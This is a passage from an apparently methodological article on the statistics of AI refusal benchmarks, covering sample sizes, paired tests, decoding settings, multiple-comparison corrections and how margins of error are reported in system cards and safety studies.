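To detect a gap of three percentage points when the two models disagree on 7% of prompts, the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.07/0.03² ≈ 610 prompts. The exact McNemar test requires slightly more because it is more conservative. If the two models answered separate sets of prompts, each set would need about 1,500.

| True gap | 4% discordant | 7% discordant | 15% discordant | 30% discordant |
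|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,140 | 5,490 | 11,800 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 790 | 1,370 | 2,940 | 5,890 |
| 3 points | 350 | 610 | 1,310 | 2,620 |
| 5 points | Impossible | 220 | 470 | 940 |

A five-point gap requires at least 5% of prompts to be discordant, which rules out one cell.

If the true gap between A and B is three points, an evaluation like the one above, with 400 prompts and 7% discordant, has only 62% power to detect it. Among evaluations that detect it, the observed gap would be too large on average, at 3.8 points, because only the larger observed gaps reach significance. The smallest gap that 400 prompts can detect with 80% power is 3.7 points.

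Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions comes from the same calculation. He assumes a variance of 1/9 for the difference on one question, which gives 969 questions to detect a three-point gap. Refusal benchmarks can need fewer, since two models that both refuse about 90% of prompts can't disagree on many of them.

### Wang's measurements

The evaluator has to estimate f before running the comparison. Wang measured the equivalent quantity for capability benchmarks, using millions of question-level answers. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data include about 1,000 answers per question from each model. Wang compared every pair of models on each benchmark, except pairs whose scores were obviously different.

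As a rule of thumb, the paired standard error is about the same as one model's own standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results from 150 models, Wang reports a paired standard error of 1.9 points and a single-model standard error of 2.2. The unpaired formula would give about 3.1.

Wang explains the rule by assuming that two language models of similar ability have the same chance of success on any given question and answer independently. Wang also assumes that these chances follow a particular U-shaped distribution across questions, with many near 0 or 1. For an average score of p, one model's variance is then p(1 − p), half of it between questions and half within them. When one model's score is subtracted from the other's, the between-question halves cancel because the same questions are hard for both. The two within-question halves add, so the difference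 also has variance p(1 − p).

For refusal rates near 90%, the rule gives a variance of about 0.09, which implies that roughly 9% of prompts are discordant. Detecting a three-point gap would then take about 785 prompts by the formula above.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, as Wang acknowledges, and the rule can fail badly for refusals. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each refused 75.0% of the time in RefusalBench, so the rule predicts that they would disagree in about 19% of matched trials, but they disagreed in only 6 of 703, or 0.9%. If the two models share a policy filter, as Weidener and colleagues' reading of Anthropic's refusals suggests, that would explain why they agree so often. Comparing closely related models may therefore take far fewer prompts than the rule suggests, and comparing models with different refusal policies may take more. Running both models on 100 or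 200 prompts gives a better estimate of f than any general rule.

### What changes under greedy decoding

Wang also split the paired noise into its within-question and between-question parts. At temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the within-question part was usually larger. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the between-question parts mostly cancel, but the randomness in their answers doesn't. (On SWE-bench Verified, Wang's site attributes only 0.22 of the 1.9 points to the choice of questions. That figure needs caution, because the paper describes its data for this benchmark as one answer per question, and separating the two parts normally takes at least two.)

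Averaging several sampled answers per prompt can make a comparison between two models much more sensitive. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging usually helps a comparison more than it helps a single refusal rate, because pairing has already cancelled much of the variance between prompts.

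Under greedy decoding, only more prompts can make the comparison more precise; more answers to the same prompts don't help. Suppose that, under sampling, the models had the same total variance of 0.0691 and three quarters of it was within prompts. Ten answers per prompt from each model would then reduce the paired standard error from 1.3 to 0.75 points, whereas ten greedy answers would leave it at 1.3.

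When each prompt gets one answer, greedy decoding probably changes the total noise little. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise was between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and within questions at 0.8, but the total was about the same. This suggests that the rule of thumb for the total may also hold for greedy comparisons. Wang saw exceptions at low temperature when models wrote out a chain of thought, and says that more data is needed.

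Greedy decoding can also change the gap between two models. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B has a 61% chance. With enough sampled answers, the one-point difference becomes statistically significant. If each model always gave its likelier answer, as greedy decoding does when one token decides the answer, both would score 100%. Similarly, a model that refuses every prompt 90% of the time could have the same refusal rate under greedy decoding as one that refuses every prompt 60% of the time. If users get sampled answers, an evaluator who wants to detect small changes in the chance of refusal should sample each prompt repeatedly.

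### Many models and many categories

At a 5% significance level, one in 20 comparisons between equally safe models gives a false positive on average. Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally safe and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%. Comparisons that share a model are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

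The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Weidener and colleagues used it for the three pairs of Opus versions, which gave a threshold of 0.0167. The p-value of 0.036 for A and B is above that threshold, so their gap would no longer be significant if we added a third model to the example and tested every pair. With 36 comparisons, the sample size needed to detect a three-point gap with 80% power rises from 610 to about 1,270.

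Holm's method is never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction and gives the same protection against false positives. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, and never lets an adjusted p-value fall below the one before it.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which presents a Python library for comparing evaluation results, used Holm's method to correct for all 36 pairwise comparisons in a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. They were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The smallest significant gap was 1.5 points.

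This probably overstates how many neighbouring ranks are uncertain. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas reconstructed data from the overall scores and used an unpaired test. He therefore calls the count of three an upper bound. Before correction, the ordinary unpaired formula gives p-values between 0.01 and 0.03 for all three gaps. If the models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, as Wang's rule implies, a paired test would reduce the standard errors by about 30%, and all three gaps would be significant even after correction. The reanalysis supports publishing the verdict on every question more strongly than it supports the claim that a third of such rankings are noise. Still, a refusal benchmark with 400 prompts can detect only much larger differences, because its standard errors are about six times as large as those on 14,042 questions.

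Comparisons within harm categories have the same problem, with much smaller samples. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories of ten prompts each, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/44, or 0.0011. If one model refuses all ten prompts in a category and the other refuses none, the exact p-value is 0.0020, which means no difference within a single category could pass the corrected test. The evaluator would need at least 11 prompts per category for any difference to reach significance, and many more to detect realistic differences.

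Some researchers don't correct for multiple comparisons. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), which compares refusals by six models, makes no correction because it uses its tests to describe patterns rather than to confirm hypotheses. That is reasonable for deciding what to investigate next, but confirming a difference in a category that stands out requires a fresh set of prompts. An evaluator who cares about only a few comparisons can reduce the correction by choosing them before seeing the results. Comparing one new model with each of eight others requires a correction for eight tests, instead of the 36 needed to compare all nine models with each other.

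## How should the uncertainty be reported?

A margin of error is useful only if readers know what it covers, and published safety results often leave this out. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports an over-refusal rate of 0.08% (± 0.09%). Taken literally, the interval runs from −0.01% to 0.17%, but a refusal rate can't be negative.

### Margins without definitions

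The section with this result doesn't define the ± or give the number of prompts, and it refers readers to an earlier system card for details of the tests. With counts, readers could compute a proper interval. For example, four refusals in 5,000 responses would also give a rate of 0.08%, with a Wilson interval of 0.03% to 0.21%. Half its width is 0.09 percentage points, the same as the published margin, but the interval extends further above the observed rate than below it, so it doesn't reach zero.

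Harmless response rates are usually far enough from 100% that readers can use the simple formula in reverse to estimate how many responses a margin is based on. The next table gives these estimates for Opus 4.1 and a newer model, using figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message.

| Model and setting | Harmless response rate | Responses if ± is a 95% margin | Responses if ± is one standard error |
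|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, standard thinking | 98.45% (± 0.46%) | 2,800 | 720 |
| Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 99.06% (± 0.36%) | 2,800 | 720 |
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 53,000 | 14,000 |
| Opus 5, on claude.ai | 98.54% (± 0.14%) | 28,000 | 7,300 |

The 95% reading is more likely, because Anthropic labels other error bars in the 2025 document as 95% intervals. In one test with such a label, an automated auditor produced 1,160 simulated conversations per model, four from each of 290 starting instructions. The caption mentions a bootstrap but not whether it resamples conversations or instructions. If the four conversations from each instruction always got the same score, resampling individual conversations would make the intervals half as wide as they should be.

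The Opus 5 card covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its sections on harmful requests and child safety don't define the ± or give prompt counts, and it refers readers to the Claude Sonnet 5 card for most of the method. All nine margins in its main table of harmless response rates fit the simple 95% formula with about 27,000 responses per thinking setting. This suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic treated every response as independent.

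Independence is doubtful if the seven languages use translations of the same prompts, which the card doesn't specify. If they do, and the verdicts on different translations have a correlation of 0.28, as Miller's results implied for mathematics questions, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.28 = 2.7 and the margins should be 1.6 times as wide. Opus 5's harmless response rate is 0.31 points below Sonnet 5's. In an unpaired comparison, that gap is significant with the published margins, which give it a margin of 0.22 points, but not with the wider ones, which give it 0.36 points. The gap might still be significant in a paired comparison, but that requires the verdict on every prompt.

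The child safety results give no margin of error for Opus 5's 100.00% score on harmful requests, where readers most need one, but they give a margin of 0.05 points for Sonnet 5's 99.95%. They also omit the number of requests tested, so readers can't use the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible failure rate.

Anthropic also notes that the results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it updates its evaluations. Readers therefore can't conclude that Opus 5 (96.34%) is less safe than Opus 4.1 (98.76% overall), especially since the 2025 tests were in English only. These documents come from a single company, so they don't show what other laboratories report. Anthropic does publish margins, unlike most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

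### A correct margin for a different question

A margin of error can be correct and still mislead readers who assume it covers new prompts. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, with and without each of five "harnesses", software that gives a model the instructions and tools to do scientific work. In the main tests, they ran every request three times at a temperature of 0.6, so the results come from sampling rather than greedy decoding.

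The standard error for each setup was the standard deviation of the rates from its three runs, divided by √3. In the most variable case, the share of requests that got a harmful answer was 50%, 30% and 26% in the three runs. The mean is 35.3%, the standard deviation is 12.9 percentage points, and the standard error is 7.4 percentage points.

Other setups varied much less. GPT-6-Luna, without a harness, explicitly refused 27.3% (± 0.7%) of requests framed as role-play. The three runs must have given 26%, 28% and 28%. For new requests of the same kind, the standard error is about 3.6 points if the three answers to a request are independent, and 6.3 points if they always agree. Applying the ± 0.7 to new requests would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of five to nine.

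Lee, Sriram and Erichson guard against this mistake by stating that their standard errors describe variation across three runs on a fixed set of requests, and leave out uncertainty from the choice of requests, the judging and the way each harness was built. They also warn that a standard error of zero means only that the three runs had the same total, and that individual responses may still differ.

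One of their results did not vary between runs but still leaves wide uncertainty about other requests. With the harness STELLA, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 4.0% (± 0.0%) of the 50 direct requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer in three runs was also 4%, so the same two requests must have drawn harmful answers every time. The Wilson interval for the rate on new requests is 1.1% to 13.5%.

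Greedy decoding routinely produces such zeros. In the running example, an evaluator could truthfully report 90.0% (± 0.0%) across three ideal greedy runs, although the standard error for new prompts is 1.5 points.

A report should also name the statistic it uses, because two measures of harm can move in opposite directions. In one of the study's comparisons, the STELLA harness lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's average rate of harmful answers from 26.7% to 22.7%, but raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in three runs from 36% to 40%. Refusal and harmful-answer rates also don't add up to 100%, because some answers are neither explicit refusals nor harmful. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46.0% of direct requests, yet 2.7% of its answers were harmful.

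### What to report

The following list would prevent most of these misreadings. The examples use the running case and the comparison between models A and B.

| What to report | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | New prompts written to the same instructions | The standard error is 1.5 points for new prompts but zero for the benchmark itself |
| Counts | 360 refusals in 400 prompts | Readers can check the interval or compute another |
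| Prompts: version, selection and grouping | All 400 prompts of version 1, unrelated to one another | With 40 templates of ten prompts each, the standard error could be 2.5 points |
| Interval method and level | 95% Wilson interval | A bare ± could mean one standard error or about two |
| Decoding and serving settings | One greedy response each, with the system prompt, length limit, engine version, numerical format, batch size and hardware | Other settings can give a different rate |
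| Rerun flips in each direction | Five to refusal, three away from it | The net change of two prompts conceals eight flips |
| Judge and its measured error | It recognised 97 of 100 refusals and 90 of 100 non-refusals | Correcting for these errors moves the rate from 90% to 92% |
| Paired differences | Only A refused 20 prompts, and only B refused 8 | Two separate intervals can overlap even when the gap is significant |
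| Harmful and benign prompts separately | 360 of 400 harmful, 12 of 250 benign | A combined score can hide over-refusal |

The settings can matter more than the choice of prompts. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several setups that a careful researcher might have chosen. The attack succeeded on 77% of prompts with Meta's recommended chat template, which is the fixed text wrapped around each message. It succeeded on 85% with the template from a popular software library, 71% when they stored the model's weights in 8 bits, and 47% without a system message. This attack searches for weaknesses in the particular setup, so an ordinary refusal test may be less sensitive to these settings.

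The report should state how the prompts were selected, because many evaluators use only part of a benchmark. Beyer and colleagues cite studies that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. They also found that papers often explain the selection poorly or not at all. Readers need to know whether the subset is random, because a subset of the hardest prompts gives a lower refusal rate than the full list.

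A single score for harmful and benign prompts together can conceal large differences between models. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 15% of benign ones, while another refuses 85% and 5%. With equal numbers of each type, both models respond as intended to 90% of prompts. A reader with only the combined score would think them equivalent, even though the first is safer and more likely to annoy users by refusing benign requests.

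The most useful supplement is a file with one row per prompt, listing the prompt's identifier, group and category, and the verdict from each run. Readers can use it to compute clustered standard errors, count flips, and compare the model with a later one on the same prompts. The prompts may be too dangerous to publish, but identifiers and verdicts don't reveal them. When space is short, the target, the counts and the interval belong in the main text, and the rest can go in an appendix.

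### Model sentences

For the running case, an evaluator could write:

> The model refused 360 of 400 harmful prompts (90.0%) in one greedy run. The 95% Wilson interval for the refusal rate on new prompts written to the same instructions is 86.7% to 92.6%, assuming that the prompts are unrelated and the judge makes no systematic errors.

If the evaluator has checked the judge and repeated the run, two more sentences cover the results:

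Correcting for the judge's measured errors gives a rate of 92% (87.2% to 98.0%). A second run with the same settings changed five verdicts to refusal and three away from it.

If the prompts came from 40 templates and the verdicts followed the pattern in the earlier grouped example, the first interval would be about 85% to 95%, and the sentence should name the template as the unit of sampling.

A result without failures needs an upper limit and the assumption about the judge:

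> The model refused all 400 harmful prompts in one greedy run. If the prompts are independent and the judge misses no failures, the failure rate on new prompts of the same kind is below 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

"The model refuses all harmful requests" would be wrong, however many times the evaluator repeated the run.

For a claim about the benchmark alone, the evaluator can leave out the sampling interval:

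> The model refused 360 of the benchmark's 400 prompts (90.0%) in one run with greedy decoding and 362 (90.5%) in a second run with the same settings. These figures apply only to this benchmark's prompts.

This wording suits a developer who checks each new version against the same list. The 362 comes from the five flips to refusal and the three away from it.

### How the list compares with published guidance

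The US government's closest guidance is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST announced it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until March 31. It was probably still a draft in July, when an international group of government bodies published guidance that builds on it and links to the initial version. Evaluators should therefore cite it as a draft unless they find a final text.

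Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several of the draft's recommendations on reporting. The draft distinguishes variation from randomly sampling the model's answers from variation due to hypothetical sampling of the test items, and treats the two as additive. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. It also cautions that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format. These recommendations agree with the list above, which also includes naming the source of variation that the interval covers.

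The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and recommend running every task several times (they use five) and reporting the variance for each task. They argue that a system that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time. For refusals, this advice is useful only when answers are sampled, because almost any model fails the same prompts on every greedy run.

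The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) in July. The guidance recommends that evaluators check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. But it excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results from its scope, and NIST's draft focuses on measuring capabilities, so evaluators have to adapt the advice in both documents to refusal rates.

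Beyer and colleagues, writing specifically about safety tests, support several items on the list: reporting uncertainty, measuring over-refusal alongside safety, documenting the exact judge and using the full dataset where possible. They also recommend using more than one judge, after comparing two popular ones on about 5.3 million responses. The attack success rates they measured with the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models.

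One suggestion for verifying a judge is to have people check about 100 of the responses it labeled. That is enough to reveal a very inaccurate judge, but not to correct a refusal rate for the judge's errors. If a model refuses 90% of prompts, only about ten of 100 random responses will be non-refusals. If the judge labels nine of those ten correctly, the Wilson interval for its specificity (the share of non-refusals it labels correctly) runs from 60% to 98%. The evaluator should include more non-refusals in the sample and report the judge's error rates on refusals and non-refusals separately.

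The main disagreement is about greedy decoding. Beyer and colleagues want safety research to move away from it because chatbots usually sample their answers, and a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still sometimes produce harmful content. They are right about claims about users of such chatbots, but a greedy rate is useful if the report labels it as greedy.

Their example shows why evaluators should name the interval method. For 75 successes in 150 prompts, they give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. They attribute the Clopper-Pearson interval to a uniform prior, but it uses no prior, and a uniform prior gives the Beta interval instead. The two intervals barely differ at 50%. They differ more with few failures or very small samples, where a reader would need to know which method was used.

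Beyer and colleagues also give counterarguments to their own position. Small datasets make research cheaper and can reveal large effects, and one study they cite found that 100 carefully chosen questions could approximate a model's score on the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU. A well-chosen subset can estimate the rate on the full benchmark with fewer prompts, but it can't make that benchmark more representative of new prompts.

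### Whether intervals invite false confidence

Someone who accepts all of these recommendations could still prefer to report only the count, as Hirschauer and colleagues advise for non-random samples, because an interval suggests a precision that unrepresentative prompts can't support. Beyer and colleagues say that uncertainty about real-world robustness is probably much higher than their interval implies, because real prompts won't all come from the same simple distribution as the benchmark.

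The objection is strongest for very large test sets. The published margin for Opus 5's harmless response rate is only ± 0.16 points, but the rate was 2.2 points higher on claude.ai, a difference about 14 times the margin. The claude.ai system prompt probably accounts for much of the difference, although the claude.ai result also uses only one of the two thinking settings. Anthropic's reviewers found that failures in several areas were concentrated in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role-play, so a test set with a larger share of such requests would probably produce a lower rate. The published margin doesn't allow for that.

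Without the interval, readers will still compare 90% with 91% and conclude that one model is safer. Beyer and colleagues found that key results in a 2024 study by Guan and colleagues would be inconclusive at the 5% level if they rested on public datasets alone. The interval is useful in that case because it shows that the public datasets are too small, whether or not they are representative.

The evaluator should therefore publish an interval only when they can describe, in the same sentence, the prompts it applies to. An evaluator can defend a modest description such as "new prompts written to the same instructions", but needs evidence about what users send before claiming that the interval applies to "harmful requests from users". An evaluator who can't describe any wider population should use the benchmark-only sentence.

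Reporting a separate rate for each type of prompt also helps, because readers can reweight the rates to match the mix of prompts their own users send. A second set of prompts written by different people helps even more. If the model refuses 360 of the first 400 prompts and 320 of another 400, the gap is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 2.5. A gap that large is unlikely to come from chance in selecting similar prompts, so the evaluator should report both rates instead of pooling them into 85% with a narrower interval.
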